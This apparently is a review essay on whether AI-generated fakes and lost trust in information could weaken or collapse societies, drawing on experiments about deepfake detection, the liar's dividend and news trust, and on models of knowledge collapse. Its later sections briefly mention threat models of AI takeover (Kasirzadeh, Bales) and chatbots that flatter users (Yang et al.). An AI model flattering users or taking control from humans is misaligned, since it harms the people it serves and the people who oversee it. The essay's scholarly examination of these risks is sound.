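Viewers now have good reason to doubt videos that look real. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them from AI generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants judged 62.5% of the videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At that accuracy, people call a genuine video genuine only about 1.7 times as often as they call an AI video genuine, so looking real is weak evidence that a video is real. Still, participants had almost no tendency to call everything AI-made, and on average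 they predicted their own accuracy almost exactly. None of the videos was political, though, and people seldom have a reason to want a video of an everyday scene to be fake.

Ferrara does not measure the epistemic tax, but he makes predictions that others can check. He expects institutions to spend more on verification, corrections to take longer, people to rely more on authenticated channels, and public figures to dismiss real evidence as fake more often. The first prediction has some early support. In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that journalists and open-source investigators find footage harder to verify, although they blame this on rising costs and shrinking access to footage as well as on AI.

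### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that a guilty person gains from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested for this advantage in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The politician's reply varied at random. Some participants saw no reply, while others saw the politician call the report fake, arguing either that nobody can tell what is true any more or that opponents were behind it. In one experiment, others saw an apology or a plain denial instead.

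Politicians gained support by falsely claiming that written reports about them were fake. Support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the reply appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it attacked opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of people declined to support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the report fake. The tactic mostly failed against video, where only one of four tests found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. The false claims did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence.

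The liar's dividend exists, but these results give little reason to think that AI created it. A plain denial that did not mention fakes worked almost as well, and the difference of 0.06 standard deviations was not statistically significant. The tactic also worked best against text, which people could always make up. But the reassuring result for video may be out of date, because the experiments ended before anyone could generate convincing video from a written prompt. The only gain against video came in November 2022, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% earlier. That was also just after an election, when people may have been more partisan. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that a fact-check can wipe out the politician's gain. This fits the worked example, because a fact-checker is one more source that can vouch for a report.

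In July 2023, during the war in Sudan, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. The recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) found that of 105 well-liked comments under his post, 91% expressed distrust of his claim and 2% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce the recording's overlapping voices, local jargon and insider jokes.

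The other case concerned Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Supporters of the army spread a story that he was dead and that all later footage of him was fake. The fact-checking organization Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of him, and 47% of them distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed attributes the story's success largely to motivated reasoning, since many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead, either as a punishment or because they hoped the war would end. AI fakes were still rare in Sudan, but people only had to know that such fakes were possible and have a reason to prefer that explanation.

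Commenters responding to an actual deepfake, like the viewer in the worked example, relied more on what they thought of the source than on the recording itself. When an Israeli news presenter posted a faked recording of the army's commander, 82% of the comments that Mohamed examined expressed distrust. Of the reasons given, 37% concerned the source and its motives, and only 10% concerned AI. These were popular comments on X, which are a poor sample of the Sudanese public.

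### Warnings, exposure and trust in the news

Warnings about AI can make people doubt true information without helping them recognize falsehoods. In an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025, *Echoes of Doubt*) showed some of the participants videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. All the participants then judged whether news items were true. Those who had seen the videos called more items false, but they were no better at telling true items from false ones. Like ordinary news coverage of AI, the videos described the threat but gave no advice on spotting it.

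Training with specific advice can have a similar side effect. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that lessons in spotting AI images can also make people more sceptical of real ones, so it tests its own lessons on both. Labels may not prevent the problem either. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, by Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), some of the 100 participants watched AI videos that were clearly disclosed as AI, and then genuine ones. They doubted the genuine videos more, and were less confident in their judgments, than people who had seen only genuine footage. The study was small and covered a single session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of scrolling.

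All these studies asked people what they believed, but a field experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, also recorded how readers behaved. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, randomly assigned readers to one of two picture quizzes. In one, readers had to identify which images were AI-generated, and they got only 28% of the answers right. In the other, they had to identify the countries where real photographs were taken, and they got 88% right. Over 17,000 people, 94% of them subscribers, took part in February and March 2025.

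The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including the newspaper itself, by up to about 0.1 standard deviations. Yet the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. The researchers explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage. Readers then trust the newspaper slightly less but need it more, because the alternatives have deteriorated more.

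This experiment is the best evidence so far on how doubt affects behaviour, and it counts against reality apathy. But nearly everyone in it already paid for a newspaper, and in a presentation of the study, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) show that the extra visits came from heavy readers. Light readers, who seem most likely to become apathetic, did not visit more or less often. The increase in visits also faded within weeks, and a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. Taking one quiz did no lasting damage to trust, but that doesn't show what constant exposure to fakes would do.

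A little evidence does support Ovadya's prediction. Mohamed cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2025), which found more cynicism among people with little confidence in their ability to deal with AI. Cynicism may well come before apathy, but a cynic can still follow the news closely. No study described here has tracked people for years to see whether doubt turns into apathy, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

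### How far the sceptics' replies succeed

Sceptics point out that people denied genuine evidence long before AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister said that he had seen fake photographs of police violence in Catalonia, and an American mayor called tapes of his own racist and sexist remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that both the photographs and the tapes were genuine. Plain denials also worked in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, which supports the sceptics' point. AI did not invent the tactic, but it could still make it more effective, since the mayor's excuse would be easier to believe now that anyone can clone a voice.

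Another reply is that partisanship, not technology, decides whether a denial works. The evidence for this is mixed. Hemedti's enemies did believe what suited them, but in the American experiments, blaming opponents raised support for the politician by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. Even where partisanship does decide whether a denial works, the premise can still be true, because if each side can reject whatever genuine evidence it dislikes, the two sides no longer share that evidence.

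Sceptics can also point out that societies managed without recordings for thousands of years, and that newspapers and courts later learned to cope with staged photographs and edited film. Ferrara replies that AI makes fakes cheaper and more numerous, and that it can also fake the people who vouch for a recording and hold conversations with the victim. But his main remedy is also a form of adaptation. He wants institutions to move from "artifact-based trust", which depends on how a recording looks, to "process-based trust", which depends on who made it and how it reached the audience. He and the sceptics differ mostly about how fast this can happen and how great a burden it will be. The burden would fall unevenly, because a television station can document where its footage came from, while a villager who films a killing on a cheap phone may have no way to prove that the video is real.

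The last reply is that alarm about misinformation does more harm than misinformation. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported in October 2026 that Hany Farid, a leading expert on deepfakes, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier used far lower estimates for unreliable news sites. The figures measure different things, but someone who applied Farid's to news reports would reject many true ones. News organizations may also profit from the alarm. Campante and colleagues calculate that the subscribers the quiz helped retain would be worth €456,000 a year to the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

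The experiment by Tulin and colleagues supports this reply, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the premise. If a short video about AI can make people reject true news, the only dispute is whether to blame the fakes or the warnings. Lost trust is also the greater danger by the sceptics' own figures. In the simulation by Acerbi and his co-authors, doubling people's acceptance of falsehoods lowers the society's score by only 1.5 points, but a fall in acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 50% would lower it by 9.5.

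No fall measured so far comes close to that size, and the German readers responded to doubt by turning to a newspaper they rated 2.9 out of 3 for trust. Many people have no newspaper they trust that much. In Schiff and colleagues' control groups, only 23% to 33% of Americans said they trusted the media. In the worked example, two viewers watch the same video, but the one who trusts the outlet ends up 92% sure that the event happened, while the one who does not ends up 18% sure. If whole parties or regions divided in this way, most people could still care about the truth but be unable to agree on it.

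## Whether losing shared information could bring a society down

If AI left a country unable to agree on basic facts, the country would be governed worse, but basic services might keep running. Writers on AI and information argue at length about whether people will believe fakes, but say much less about why a confused society would collapse. Harari's own theory gives a good reason to doubt that it would.

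### Why more fiction might matter

Harari argues in *Nexus* that shared stories hold large societies together better than truth does. If he is right, it is unclear why fake news would cause the collapse of a civilization that developed around shared myths.

His theory gives two answers. First, a network that ignores reality fails, at least when the mistake has practical consequences. A kingdom can bring in its harvest while everyone wrongly believes that the king descends from the sun, but people starve if officials wrongly believe that the harvest is twice its real size. Second, a story unites only the people who share it. Money works because everyone accepts the same notes, and if each half of a country thought the other half's notes were worthless, the two halves would stop trading. AI can write a thousand rival stories as easily as one, so it may divide people even if any one of those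 stories, shared by everyone, would have united them.

Both answers are reasonable, but history suggests that what they describe would not lead to collapse. Between 1959 and 1961, Chinese officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people died. Yet the Communist Party is still in power. North Korea has fed its people propaganda since 1948 and survived a famine in the 1990s. The Soviet Union, Harari's example of a state that failed through bad information, lasted nearly seventy years. These governments kept order by force, so their survival shows that a dictatorship can outlast enormous errors, but doesn't show whether a free society can.

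Rival stories have broken up states. In Yugoslavia, Serbian and Croatian state television broadcast competing accounts of who was attacking whom, and the wars of the 1990s killed more than 100,000 people. Propaganda was only one cause among several, however, and new states took over the work of the old one. Low trust alone seems to do less damage. In surveys since the 1990s, fewer than one in ten Brazilians have said that most people can be trusted, but Brazil still holds elections and counts the votes. (Distrusting strangers is not the same as disagreeing about facts, so the comparison is loose.)

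Harari's theory therefore predicts authoritarian order or fragmentation better than it predicts collapse. When citizens cannot agree, whoever commands the police and the army has an excuse and an opportunity to take over, and Harari expects dictatorships to contain the chaos more easily than democracies would. A society would collapse only if soldiers and officials also no longer agreed on whom to obey, and nobody else was strong enough to restore order.

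### The direct route

Losing shared information might destroy a society by itself, or it might stop the society from coping with another crisis, such as a pandemic, a war or a financial crash. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, come close to arguing for the first. They expect synthetic content to grow so fast that nobody can check most of it. Newspapers would use AI to save money, platforms would filter for material that merely looks trustworthy, and scientific papers would cite one another's invented results. Each decision would make business sense, but together they would make the truth too hard for most people to find, even though the technology for finding it existed. Democracy, science and markets all depend on shared knowledge, so collective decisions would get steadily worse.

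Grey and Segerie say that this could lead to gradual disempowerment and "perhaps catastrophic risk", but they offer no evidence for the catastrophic risk. That step is also the weakest part of the argument, because a society's survival depends mostly on information that citizens don't argue about. A water company, for example, measures the chlorine in its own tanks. A bank that loses money to forged documents will pay to check them, even if its customers would never pay to check the news. Anyone who claims that losing shared information would directly cause collapse has to explain how public confusion would reach the people who run the waterworks, and why they would not notice.

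Finance is the most plausible case, because a bank can fail if enough depositors believe it is about to and withdraw their money. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, as alarm spread partly through social media and group chats. The bank had real losses, but fakes could start a similar run on a sound one. Three days later, the US government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and the panic subsided. The guarantee worked because depositors believed the announcement was genuine and the government would pay. If the public had believed no announcements, it would have been much harder to calm. This danger belongs to the indirect route, in which people cannot respond to a crisis.

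### Losing knowledge without any lies

A society might also lose its shared knowledge even if everybody tells the truth. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. In their model, a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge about shares, bonds and the economy, and specific knowledge about her own income, plans and tolerance for risk. Each kind makes the other more useful. People usually acquire both through the same effort, and some of the general knowledge reaches others, but people don't consider that benefit when they decide how hard to study.

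Now an AI agent offers the investor advice that fits her own situation. She sensibly studies less, and her decisions improve. But she and everyone else also add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. As the stock shrinks, learning becomes less useful, because specific facts are hard to interpret without general ones, so people study even less. The model can settle in one of two lasting states. In one, there is enough general knowledge to make learning worthwhile, and learning replenishes that knowledge. In the other, general knowledge has fallen to zero. As AI advice becomes more accurate, more starting points lead to zero, and above a certain accuracy they all do. Welfare can therefore rise at first as the advice improves and then fall.

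In the model, general knowledge falls to zero only if people cut their effort sharply when AI helps them, and nobody has measured how sharply they do. The main assumption is that new general knowledge comes from human effort. When the economists let AI generate some knowledge, as "synthetic data", the stock settled at a low level rather than zero, provided that such data could not fully replace human learning. AI systems increasingly produce new general knowledge, which weakens this assumption. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also criticizes the assumption, along with the fixed division of knowledge into two kinds. It adds that people raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that the economists' proposed remedy, making AI advice deliberately less precise, is politically infeasible.

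Some evidence supports the first part of the process. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that people read and write Wikipedia articles less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. A programmer who gets her answer from a chatbot leaves no public answer for the next person. This matters little while the chatbot can answer that person too, but it may matter when a new programming language appears that nobody has written about.

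This is not evidence that a society would collapse, because the model contains no government, food supply or crisis. "Knowledge collapse" is the name of a state in its equations. The model does show that defeating misinformation would not necessarily protect shared knowledge. The economists find one remedy that always helps in the model: getting better at collecting and sharing what people learn.

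### Epistemic security and the indirect route

The indirect route to collapse also requires a separate crisis. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) examined this route in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, during the first year of Covid-19. They studied epistemic security, which means protecting a society's ability to produce, share and use reliable information. Researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's defence laboratory held workshops on six imaginary crises. These included an economic collapse, a state's fake news campaign and "epistemic babble", in which the population can no longer tell truth from fiction.

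Another of the six was a global health crisis. The participants mapped the people who would try to end the crisis, the hostile actors who would obstruct them, and the public and other groups whom both sides would try to influence. They then looked for places to intervene. Hostile actors can spread false claims with few resources, while accurate advice has to compete for attention. Close-knit online communities may reject that advice, and people who see it may be unable to judge whether its source is reliable. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary of the work, concludes that people are less likely to act together if they don't agree on what the crisis is or whether a proposed response will work.

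This could matter even if AI changed few minds. Suppose that each person with a new disease would infect three others in a population without immunity, and that a vaccine protects everyone who takes it. If 70% of people take it, each case leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new cases on average, and the outbreak dies out. If distrust lowers that to 60%, each case leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new cases, and the outbreak grows. A modest loss of trust can therefore determine whether an outbreak grows when vaccination is near the level needed to stop it. Well above or below that level, the same loss changes the number of deaths but not whether the outbreak grows. In a year without an epidemic, hardly anyone would notice the distrust.

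Covid-19 offers evidence for the first half of this route. CSER reports that false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus damaged trust in health authorities and slowed the public response. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the report's authors, goes further and argues that bad information could prevent a society from saving itself even when it was clear how to do so. But governments kept functioning through the pandemic, and people still had food. A deadlier disease would be a greater threat to a society's survival, but its danger would also be harder to deny. People might still accept the danger too late in a fast epidemic, and they are less likely to be convinced by slow dangers such as climate change.

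The workshops can't show how likely any of this is, since the participants invented the crises. The same is true of later scenarios from the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* describes as hypothetical. Such scenarios are useful for finding weak points that a government can fix before a crisis, such as the lack of a trusted source of emergency advice.

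### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how the indirect route could end in collapse. She contrasts a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with what she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society over years until one shock brings it down for good. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", whose letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement.

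1. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. People can no longer rely on official documents or on messages that seem to come from friends.
2. Other damage has built up alongside this. Governments watch their citizens closely, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into two hostile blocs.
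3. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity.
4. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash. Protests and riots follow.
5. Years of disinformation now have their effect. People distrust one another and the authorities, which deepens the unrest and obstructs attempts to restore order. Failing AI systems also disrupt hospitals and communications.
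6. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

Manipulation and lost trust make repair harder at the fifth step, but they don't cause the blackout or crash the markets. Without the cyberattack, the world in this scenario would be miserable and divided but would still have electricity. The blackout would be a disaster even without the disinformation, but people might then follow instructions, share supplies and wait for engineers to restore the power. The scenario doesn't establish whether that difference would separate recovery from collapse, which is the crucial question.

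Kasirzadeh also doesn't say how much damage is too much. Her hypothesis depends on critical thresholds beyond which a small shock can have enormous effects, but she puts evaluating them outside the scope of her paper. Without them, nobody can tell how close a society is to collapse. Supporters of the hypothesis can treat every new harm as another step towards collapse without having to treat a quiet decade as evidence against it. She accepts that the idea needs simulations and careful monitoring, and argues that its complexity makes it more realistic than stories about a single rogue machine.

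She also considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This is fair, but countries can also help one another through these connections. The countries that caught the virus from one another also shared its genetic sequence and bought one another's vaccines. The pandemic is therefore also evidence that the world can absorb a very large shock.

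Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. He lists four ways in which harms from AI could weaken a society's response to its problems. Inequality could turn people against the state, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, rich people could protect themselves and lose interest in everyone else's troubles, and a degraded supply of information could make it hard to agree on what the problems are. But the main dangers he draws from this are extreme concentration of power, humans losing control of important decisions to AI, and a takeover by AI. He mentions greater vulnerability to pandemics and nuclear war only in a footnote. Someone who accepts his account of lost information might therefore think dictatorship more likely than collapse. Bales calls the final step of his argument speculative and claims only that it is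 plausible enough to investigate.

### What would have to be shown

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat that step most carefully in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October study of how AI failures might spread and what might stop them. They write that information disorder may "amplify other failures", because unreliable emergency messages and low trust can obstruct the response to a blackout, a military crisis, a pandemic or an economic shock. They recommend measuring how much it impairs coordination, since the amount of synthetic content is a poor guide to that. For example, a single false evacuation order could do great harm if people obeyed it.

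Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that evidence for one step in a chain is not evidence for the whole chain. Even if AI spreads falsehoods, emergency services might not fail, and if they did, the society might still recover. Several systems may also fail together because they share a weakness, without one causing the others to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate how likely a compound failure is or claim that it is more likely than a single direct disaster. They say a permanent collapse requires "a further causal argument", which they do not supply for information disorder.

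Some invented numbers illustrate what such an argument would have to establish. Suppose that a society has a 2% chance each year of a crisis severe enough to threaten it, and that 1% of such crises end in collapse. Its risk of collapse over fifty years is about 1%. If losing shared information raised the share of crises that end in collapse to 5%, the fifty-year risk would be almost 5%. Collapse would still be unlikely, but the increase would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. The size of the increase depends entirely on how much losing shared information worsens a crisis, which none of the persuasion and trust experiments measured. Researchers could begin to estimate this by comparing how well high-trust and low-trust places recover from similar disasters.

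### What researchers expect

Specialists disagree about how worried to be. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could cause a systemic decline in people's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They describe three mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended harm from chatbots that flatter their users. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people let AI do their thinking and may get worse at it. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output. Yang, Casper and colleagues say these loops are already making ideas more alike and may later split people into separate camps.

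They argue that these mechanisms probably reinforce one another. For instance, someone who has stopped working out answers for herself may be easier to persuade, and if she publishes what a chatbot told her, that text may be used to train the next one. This worry is broader than the fear of a flood of fakes, which sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier call overblown, and much of it could come true without any deepfakes.

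The 30 authors include Thomas Costello, Kobi Hackenburg and Kellin Pelrine, who worked on the persuasion experiments, and David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, two of the best-known researchers on misinformation. Seger and Kasirzadeh are also authors. Misinformation researchers are therefore divided about the danger, mostly over whether AI will seriously damage public knowledge. On the consequences of such damage, Yang and colleagues say that humanity's ability to handle other risks "may depend" on how resilient its institutions are, which is a cautious version of the indirect route. They also think AI could greatly improve public reasoning, though not by default.

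*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. On average, the experts estimated a 12.8% chance that false or misleading information from AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new precautions. This risk was among the five most severe of 24. Asked to name their three greatest concerns, 21.6% of the experts chose "loss of consensus reality", not far behind the 26.8% who chose weapons and cyberattacks.

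The 12.8% covers false information that AI generates or spreads inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation was a separate category. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output), or a global failure of democracy. Modern societies have survived losses much greater than $100 billion, and governments can function without democracy. An expert could therefore give a high figure while thinking collapse almost impossible.

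Saeri and colleagues warn that the participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that worried experts may have been more likely to volunteer. Specialists have also tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the participants put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks, though they no longer rated false information above 10%.
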